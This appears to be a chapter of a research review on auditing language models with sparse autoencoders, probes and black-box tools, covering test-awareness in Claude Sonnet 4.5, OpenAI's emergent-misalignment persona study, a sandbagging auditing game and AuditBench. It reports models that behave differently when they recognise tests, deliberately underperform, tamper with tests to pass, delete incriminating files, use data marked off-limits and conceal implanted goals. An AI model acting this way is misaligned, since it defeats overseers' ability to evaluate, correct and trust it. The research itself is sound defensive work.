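Two well-documented examples from 2025 support the argument for unsupervised methods. In both, developers used SAEs to examine their own models and found something auditors could use. Anthropic found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was in a test. OpenAI linked malicious behaviour in versions of GPT-4o to a latent for toxic characters. Both teams compared two versions of a model and examined the latents that had changed most, rather than reading through a whole dictionary.

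### Comparing two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that came out with the model, covers what the company believes was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. The auditors trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They checked that the SAE reconstructed other snapshots about as well. Then they ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model, averaged each latent's value over all tokens, and ranked the latents by how much they had changed:

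change = average in final model − average in early snapshot

Most of the texts came from tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to blackmail someone. The table shows where four latents ranked among those that had increased most. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
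| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Many of the other latents in the top ten concerned formatting, such as colons after field names in structured data, so a person had to pick out the interesting ones. People also replaced the automatic descriptions of all four latents in the table with their own labels.

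Ordinary documents produced almost no change, and the changes on random chat questions mostly concerned the chat format, so the rise in latents for fakery seems specific to the tests. On the synthetic honeypots, the auditors ran the SAE on the prompts alone, so the rise there did not come from the model's own words. On the other tests they included the replies, in which the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test.

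Some latents became less active on the honeypot tests over the course of training, including one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's behaviour had genuinely improved.

Averaging over tokens favours latents that fire often. Suppose a formatting latent fires on every token and its value rises from 2.0 to 2.3, so its average rises by 0.3. A latent for planning a deception, which never fired before, now fires at 10 on one token in 100. Its average rises by only 0.1, so it ranks lower. The comparison found no latents for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warned that this doesn't rule them out.

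### Suppressing the recognition of tests

The auditors then tested whether recognising a test affected what the model did. They subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, from the model's activations at every token. Ten were the directions of SAE latents, including the four in the table and six that the auditors found in other ways, such as checking which latents were active when the model mentioned being tested. The other four were difference vectors, each computed from a pair of short contrasting texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

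| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a vector suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or not at all. As a control, the auditors suppressed ten random latents at the same strength. The model took no misaligned actions in any of those runs, which numbered about 1,000 if each latent was tried on every prompt. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would cause misaligned actions. The control is less convincing for the vectors from contrast pairs, because the auditors gave all the latent vectors the same length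 but left the contrast vectors at different lengths.

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts, so recognising tests can explain only part of the newer model's improvement. The early snapshot reacted more strongly to suppression and in some cases misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

The auditors also tested suppression in longer conversations, which an automated auditor ran across 50 scenarios. Suppressing either the fake-content latent or the fictional-versus-real pair increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. In one scenario, the normal model refused to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use". With the fake-content latent suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so broke the policy. When the model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful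 goals of its own.

Suppressing the model's recognition of tests might have had other effects. In one honeypot, the model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes this, so suppression may have made it think less carefully. A vector could also have represented ethical behaviour as well as recognition of tests. Anthropic considered this less likely, because neither the contrast pairs nor the texts that activated the latents were about good or bad behaviour.

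### Did the Claude audit need an SAE?

Auditors already had good reason to suspect that the model recognised tests, because it often said so. It said it was being tested, or refused on similar grounds, in about 13% of the automated auditor's transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute found unprompted comments about being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios, up from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research found clear references to being tested in 58% of its tests, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic focused mainly on test recognition because such comments had become more common during training and the related latents had grown stronger.

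Transcripts couldn't show whether the model also recognised tests without mentioning them. The case of the deleted files is some evidence that it did. The model's normal reply did not mention a test, but it changed completely when the auditors suppressed a vector for being tested.

That vector came from a contrast pair, so finding it took two short texts and no SAE, which fits Google DeepMind's observation that SAEs did no better here. The auditors also got useful evidence from a method that uses only the two models' output scores for each possible next token:

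amplified score = final + α × (final − earlier)

Setting α = 1 exaggerates whatever training changed. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made comments about tests more frequent. In one scenario, the amplified model identified the test, which the normal model had not mentioned.

The SAE suggested associations that an auditor would probably not have thought of. For example, the latent for "rationalism and AI safety" fires on text about LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI safety, and few auditors would write a contrast pair about a website. The rise in this latent's activation suggests that the scenarios resembled text about AI safety from the model's training data.

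Once the concept was known, the latents measured it poorly. The auditors collected ten replies from the early snapshot for each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among replies that did not mention a test, the four latents distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. The auditors used the latents' average values as scores and did not compare them with a trained probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would have done better.

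### Models that turned malicious

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, a short round of extra training, also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, using 6,000 examples for each. When they asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

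The OpenAI team wanted to know why such narrow training had such broad effects. It used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on 136 billion tokens from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. That is at least eight times as many tokens as any SAE in Gemma Scope used. The search had four steps:

1. The researchers ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models.
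2. They added each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations and kept the 40 that most increased malicious answers.
3. For each of these 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects and checked that subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the malicious answers.

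Even with one answer per question, steps 2 and 3 require about 70,000 answers (1,000 × 44 + 40 × 15 × 44). A single vector from a contrast pair would need only 660 answers (15 × 44) to tune its strength.

The strongest latent was number 10 in the ranking, which the researchers named "toxic persona". In web text, it fired most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

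Adding the latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When it was offered a single wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. Six of the other nine latents were at least loosely related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason why training strengthened the persona. Adding the latent to the original model made the model better at predicting the bad advice in the training data and worse at predicting almost all of the good advice. A toxic character is presumably more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it reduces the training error. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations.

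### How early the latent gave a warning

The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000, to see how much bad data it takes to cause the problem. At 5% bad data, the toxic-persona latent was already substantially more active, though the models still scored 0% on the test for malicious behaviour. Malicious answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

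The warning was early in that it took less bad data to trigger. The experiment didn't measure whether it would come earlier during a single training run. The researchers already knew which latent to watch because they had found it in clearly misaligned models. Someone facing the problem for the first time would have had to notice it among 2.1 million latents.

It is also unclear what the warning means for a model trained on 5% bad data. That model gave no malicious answers in the test, so the latent may have detected the bad training examples, not a dangerous model. This would still be useful, but an auditor with access to the data could find many of those examples by reading it. More than 99% of random samples of 100 examples would contain at least one bad one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The auditor would still have to recognise it, which could be hard with insecure code or subtly wrong medical advice.

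A more specific behavioural test might also have given an earlier warning. In the code mixtures, the score on a test for security flaws in the model's own code rose above its normal level before the score on any test for broader misbehaviour did.

Another experiment is closer to a realistic early warning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% on the usual questions, but the toxic-persona latent was more active than in a version trained without cheating. In other tests, the cheating model deceived users more often and was more likely to remove safety checks. The latent's higher activity might have prompted an auditor to look for such problems, although the researchers designed the extra tests because they already suspected subtler effects.

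A low value for the latent doesn't prove that a model is safe. Fine-tuning on text written by people also led to some malicious answers, mostly in models that had become incoherent, and the latent hardly responded. Wang and colleagues think these answers have a different cause, but an auditor relying on the latent would have missed them.

### Could simpler methods have found the persona?

The malicious behaviour was known before the study began, so only the explanation was unexpected. Part of that explanation was also visible in text. When the researchers trained a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or other characters without rules. Someone reading those transcripts could have suspected that the model was playing a role. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so there were no such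 transcripts to read.

Wang and colleagues cite concurrent research by Soligo and colleagues that reproduced the main steering result without an SAE. Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activation for aligned replies from the average for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. This method requires replies that someone has already labelled as misaligned.

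The OpenAI researchers also tested their search with less prior knowledge. They ranked latents by how much each one changed on the training examples, without using the 44 test questions. The toxic-persona latent came 58th, and three sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. At five minutes per latent, an auditor could read the top 100 in a working day and would find all four.

Recognising the latents' importance would be harder. Three of the four have names that suggest sarcasm or satire, which would be unlikely to worry an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour. In the original study, the researchers identified the important latents by steering with each one and measuring malicious answers, which requires a test for the behaviour. They acknowledge that they don't know how well they could identify the important latents without such a test.

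Even so, the result is better evidence that SAEs can help with discovery than Anthropic's audit is. The SAE reduced 2.1 million candidates to 100 using only the training data, whereas a difference of means on the same data would have produced one vector with no description. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods. They also say their case was easy because the fine-tuning was short and narrow, and the misbehaviour was common and already known. A normal post-training run changes many more things at once.

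After the discovery, the SAE also helped separate kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on obviously bad advice had higher values on a latent for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly bad advice. The toxic-persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors. A single difference vector would have blended these effects, though one could compute a separate vector for each kind of misbehaviour, as Soligo and colleagues did.

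A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses the same comparison to trace misalignment back to training data. It takes the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field. A person then selects from these, favouring latents whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or mockery, along with weakened latents for refusals and empathy. The selection is therefore a search for known signs of misalignment. This is a sensible way to study a known effect, but it could discard a new kind of misalignment that shows none of these signs.

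### Model internals in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic continued to use SAEs in its audits, including in the white-box section of its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the auditors trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Its latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To explain an action, the auditors calculated which latents influenced it most. The auditor has to choose the action but not the concept, so this method can still reveal concepts the auditor did not expect.

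Anthropic also used the same SAE for measurement. *Section 4b*, another part of that summary, describes an automated system that chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and awareness of being tested, and regularly checked samples of training transcripts for them. Anthropic had named these concepts in advance, so probes could also do this, although a company that already has an SAE would save the cost of labels.

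Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic again checked whether the model recognised tests without saying so, and whether suppressing this awareness changed its behaviour. Anthropic had run this experiment in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Later Claude models provide clearer examples of information missing from transcripts. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware of breaking rules as it did so. According to a summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card by Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks that offered opportunities to fool the grader. It almost never mentioned this awareness, which affected how it presented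 its work (it added caveats, for instance) but not the code itself.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour. These results support reading activations in an audit, but are not evidence that SAEs work better than probes.

Google's published work on misalignment in Gemini relies more on behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* added a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning how well a model can avoid detection and understand its own circumstances. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* tested what several Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 models did when given an opportunity to cause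 harm. In one test, the model reviewed an upgrade to a scheming detector and could try to weaken it.

OpenAI mainly reads its models' written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an alignment test that simulates 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

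This check can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic cited the same weakness in 2025 as a reason for examining Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. Apollo Research also tested Astra and found that it voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

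OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence. Astra could do more without writing out its reasoning, had more control over what it wrote, and was less likely to include incriminating details. The company says it is investigating alternatives, including methods that monitor activations. These are most clearly needed to detect sandbagging, or covert underperformance. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

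## A blinded audit for hidden underperformance

Sandbagging, which OpenAI said it would probably fail to catch in Astra, directly threatens safety tests. If a model hides what it can do, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In December 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which used a game to test how well auditors can detect sandbagging. A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" had to work out which were underperforming on purpose. Each team had three or four people, and the blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models.

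### The five models

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The red team trained them to answer like the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the models could still perform better. Cedar underperformed on several tests. It scored 75% on a set of reasoning problems, for example, but 90% with the password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, where it scored 28% without the password and 41% with it.

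The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a model of 73 billion parameters. The blue team also had the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be harmless, for comparison.

To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to Cedar and Oak and at most 50% to the other models. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them.

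| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate after 160 hours | Estimate after 80 more hours, with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model harmless. In its first report, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the Oak score it suspected most, reasoning, was genuine. The team's estimates are probably more extreme than its beliefs, since the rules rewarded confidence.

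The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on black-box methods. It tried many prompts on each model and looked for surprising improvements, but harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones. Maple's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% once the prompt included an example of a successful game. The opponent always played the same way, so Maple could win by copying the example, but the team took the improvement as strong evidence of sandbagging. The team also found Yew's mistakes suspicious because it expected such a large model to do better than the small one.

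### Building and calibrating the probes

The blue team had good reason to try deception probes. *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*, earlier AI Security Institute work by Bloom and Taylor, had reported that such probes did consistently well on models instructed to sandbag.

The team largely followed Apollo's method, with prompts that told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. For each model, it trained one probe on a middle layer and one on the final layer. It relied mainly on the final layer because it feared the red team had changed only the last few layers, and it had no time to test the rest.

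A raw probe score means little by itself. A probe trained on short factual statements might, for instance, give high scores to any long calculation. The blue team therefore also measured each model's scores on ordinary conversations and looked at the difference:

calibrated score = score on the test − typical score on ordinary conversations

The baseline set was small and simple, and included a greeting, a question about the capital of France and a one-sentence explanation of photosynthesis. Maple's final-layer scores on the tests were high compared with this baseline, which made the team more suspicious of Maple even though it was harmless. After the game, the researchers used Alpaca as a larger and more varied baseline, and the difference disappeared.

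For example, suppose a model's typical probe score is 1.1 on the tests, 1.0 on a broad range of harmless chats and 0.2 on a handful of very short ones. With the same model and probe, using the short chats as the baseline gives an alarming-looking calibrated score of 0.9, while using the broad set gives 0.1.

Even with a bigger baseline, the auditor has to assume that the model behaves honestly on it. If the model is deceptive there too, its baseline score will be too high, and subtracting that score will hide some of the deception on the tests. The auditor wants baseline texts that resemble the tests, but a sandbagging model is most likely to underperform on those texts.

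### Why the team didn't trust a correct signal

The probes pointed clearly to Cedar. Its probe scores were high on many of the tests, at both layers, with and without calibration, and no other model showed as consistent a pattern. The researchers later confirmed that the scores were lower when they gave Cedar the password and in the original Llama model. The difference remained when they controlled for whether each answer was right. Only the tic-tac-toe results were puzzling, since the probes tended to score Cedar higher in games it played correctly than in games it deliberately played badly.

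If the blue team had accused only the model with consistently high scores, it would have classified four of the five models correctly, all but Oak. That rule is easy to choose in hindsight, but at the time the team wasn't sure the probes were detecting deception at all.

Its checks could not settle this. One set of 53 artificial chats included only seven that were clearly harmless, so a probe that raised no false alarms on those seven could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 35% (at 95% confidence). In another check, the team told each model to sandbag to see whether the probe scores rose as performance fell. They didn't for Oak, so the team ignored Oak's probes. This was the right decision, because Oak's scores turned out to be no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, an informal commentary on the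 game, write that they still don't understand why the probes failed on Oak.

The red team had also trained unrelated habits into some of the models, which caused false alarms. The blue team had to explain why it believed the high probe scores on Cedar but not those on other models, even though its black-box evidence suggested that Cedar was harmless. A probe score gives a referee much less to examine than a transcript, which the referee can read to judge whether a mistake looks deliberate. Taylor and colleagues think a closer look at which tokens scored highest would have given the team more confidence, though probably not indisputable evidence.

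Later work makes the team's caution look more reasonable. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the code Apollo had released for setting its probe's threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues also trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These probes were about as useful as the deception probes. They fired on Cedar in some tests but not on the reasoning problems, and they missed Oak.

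### Sparse autoencoders after the game

The blue team didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Computing is only part of the cost estimated earlier, and the team's time limit began when it received the models. It could prepare texts and code for its probes before then, but it couldn't start training SAEs without the models' activations.

A public SAE would have saved most of this work. Goodfire had released one for Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind both Cedar and Oak. But the three harmless models came from three other models. The rules barred the blue team from trying to identify the original models, and choosing a matching SAE could have broken that rule.

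Once they knew the answers, the researchers ran Goodfire's SAE, which has 65,536 latents and reads layer 50, on Cedar, Oak and the original Llama model. They collected the strongest latents on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts and on the tests from the game. Each number in brackets is how many of the 100 prompts had that latent among their ten strongest.

| Model | Most frequent latent on harmless prompts | Strongest latent on the game's tests |
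| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama | Step-by-step reasoning (20) | Explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request |
| Cedar | Explaining a programming error (100) | Explaining a programming error |
| Oak | Careful explanation with hedging (99) | Explaining a programming error |

A latent for rejecting the user's request was also among Oak's ten strongest on 60 of the harmless prompts. Latents for errors, hedging and refusal could be signs that a model is knowingly giving wrong answers or holding something back. Taylor and colleagues think these patterns could have raised suspicion even without the original model for comparison.

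But the original Llama model would have looked suspicious too. Its strongest latent on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model never explicitly refused anything in them. An auditor could easily have taken this as a sign of sandbagging. Cedar's second most frequent latent on the harmless prompts was described as being about Indonesian and Malay grammar, which suggests that some latent descriptions no longer fitted the retrained model, or never fitted well.

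The researchers also examined a latent described as "the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". It fired more on the tests when Cedar was sandbagging than when Cedar had the password, but only after they adjusted for the latent's unusually low values on ordinary prompts. How strongly it fired was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. In Oak, the password did not significantly change how strongly the latent fired.

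Taylor and colleagues say they remain "largely divided" over whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. They had no SAE results for Baobab, Maple or Yew, so they couldn't tell how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless model. They also chose the suggestive latents after learning which models were sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom say the SAE work was fairly quick and left perhaps too much room for personal interpretation, and they think a longer study might show that SAEs are clearly useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a public summary of the project, is more positive and describes both probes and SAEs as useful for identifying sandbagging, though fragile. The evidence supports only the claim that SAEs are possibly useful. A fair test would give new auditors SAEs for both harmless and sandbagging models and ask them to identify which are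 sandbagging without knowing the answer beforehand.

### Training on a single correct answer

The most revealing method was much simpler. In the second phase, the blue team chose a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably answered correctly and the suspect model reliably got wrong. It trained the suspect model repeatedly on Claude's answer, then reran the whole test. The team expected far more improvement from a model that was hiding an ability than from one that lacked it.

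| Model and test | Sandbagging on this test? | Before | After training | When the researchers ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar, reasoning | Yes | 75% | 92% | During the game |
| Oak, hacking | Yes | 28% | 64% | Afterwards |
| Baobab, science questions | No | 55% | 65% | During the game |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | No | 61% | 71% | During the game |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | No | 5% | 59% | Afterwards |

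Cedar's large gains across several tests convinced the blue team that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, so it trained Oak on other tasks. When Oak's hacking didn't improve, the team wrongly lowered its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. Later training on the hacking exercise raised Oak's score by 36 percentage points, which would probably have revealed the sandbagging. But that gain overstated how much ability Oak was hiding, since the password raised the score by only 13 points.

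Harmless models also improved, so a ten-point gain is weak evidence of sandbagging. The team also kept the stage of training with the best score, which probably inflated every model's gain somewhat. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. An auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be may not care whether an ability was hidden or just poorly used, since training brings it out either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging.

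The auditor needs permission to train the model, which the AI Security Institute says outside testers don't always get. The auditor also needs a correct answer to train on, and open-ended research tasks may not have one. A model that recognises training could perform well during training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Probes and SAEs avoid some of these problems, because an auditor can use them to read a model's activations without changing the model or knowing the right answer.

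### One team and a few models

Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate any method's detection rate. A team flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The result also depends heavily on how hard the red team tries to mislead. In a 40-hour practice game where the red team made little effort to do so, the same kinds of black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models without flagging any harmless ones.

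*AuditBench* (2026) contrasts the game with an earlier audit in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. But the tasks were quite different, because the earlier audit had no harmless models and so nobody could lose by making a false accusation.

Cedar and Oak may also differ from models that decide to sandbag. They learned to imitate a weaker model, perhaps automatically, and may have been unaware that they were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues suggest that probes might work better on a model that understood what it was doing.

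That is plausible, but Cooney and colleagues' results are a reason not to count on it. They trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or a belief, and checked in the models' written reasoning that the models were aware of it. Apollo's type of probe was right about half the time when lies and honest answers counted equally, no better than guessing. A new probe trained on follow-up questions reached 65%.

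Larger probes with far more training data have since done better. *Telling FIBS* describes probes trained on 163,016 transcripts. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. The best probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the training transcripts are largely artificial, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning.

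## AuditBench: which tools help find a behaviour nobody has named

*AuditBench* tests a harder task than the sandbagging game, where the blue team knew what kind of problem to look for. As in the opening example, nobody tells the auditor what is wrong with the model. Researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme released the benchmark in March 2026. The auditor is an AI agent that can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, so the researchers could compare tools by how often the agent succeeded with each.

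### Fifty-six models that keep a secret

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives nothing but praise to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

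The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way. When models were asked about the behaviour, the confession rate was about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for conversation-trained ones, according to the March summary of *AuditBench*.

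The team therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The simpler method trains them on confessions that a language model has rewritten to remove the secret. The stricter method also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it cut the rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways to implant them and two ways to hide them gives 56 models.

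The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model being audited, and in most tool sets it gets one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool sets, for a total of 11,648 audits.

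This scoring is generous. The investigator gets ten guesses and every model has a hidden behaviour, so there is no penalty for a false accusation, unlike in the sandbagging game. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how a real audit would go.

### Black-box search did best

The table shows success rates from the corrected version of *AuditBench*. In the original version, a mistake in the training data made some of the strictly trained models invent the user's next message after their own reply. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. Before the correction, the rate for conversation alone was about 37%.

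| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper: the model continues raw text, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper: the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper: the model continues a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
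| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The helper made a large difference. The same three techniques added nothing when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

The white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles (described below), two kinds of steering vector, and the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if a middle layer were its last. On average, these five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the simpler secrecy training. On conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. With stricter secrecy training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models.

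The four groups are the same size, so these changes almost cancel out. Honesty steering lowered the average, and the other white-box tools alone would show an average gain of about three points. The strongest were activation oracles and a steering vector based on confessions. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four groups.

The success of the best black-box tool also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two document-trained groups, but its average on the conversation-trained groups works out to about 31%. Continuing raw text suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with stricter secrecy training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the investigator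 less successful. Nobody knows which group best resembles a model with a real hidden flaw.

Some of the smaller models released alongside the main 56 may be poor test cases because they hardly have the behaviour that the tools are meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them, all based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of their replies to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. All of the 70-billion-parameter models showed theirs more strongly than the original Llama did.

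### How latents pointed to AI regulation

In one case, SAEs did help the investigator find a behaviour it usually missed. A document-trained model with the simpler secrecy training expressed scepticism about regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE latents.

The tool ran 50 general questions through the model and read the activations with the Goodfire SAE that Taylor and colleagues had also used. It listed the 50 strongest latents at each token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed latents for syntax and any tokens whose latents had no common theme. The remaining latents included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until it found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

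This is the kind of discovery that supporters of SAEs have in mind. Nobody had labelled examples, and Goodfire had trained the SAE on the original Llama model without knowing about the implanted behaviour. But other tools did better on the same model. The investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with either prefilling or text completion and a helper.

The result may also overstate how well the SAE works, because this model was one of the 12, out of 56, that the researchers used to develop their tools. They used those 12 to choose settings, including how strictly to filter the latents.

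None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. When the model wrote the user's message, it often wrote as someone from Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The SAE tool probably failed because its 50 general questions did not activate the relevant latents.

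### Why good evidence often went unused

AuditBench also tested each tool without the investigator. It ran the tool on a fixed set of prompts, and a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the investigator, a mismatch the paper calls the "tool-to-agent gap".

Part of the gap comes from how the test works. It counted a tool as successful on a model if 10% of the tool's outputs were strong evidence, so nine out of ten could be irrelevant. A judge who already knows the behaviour can pick out the useful output, but an investigator has to work out which of many possible behaviours the outputs suggest.

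SAEs failed in this way on a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The investigator saw this latent and asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but didn't give the model an impossible problem.

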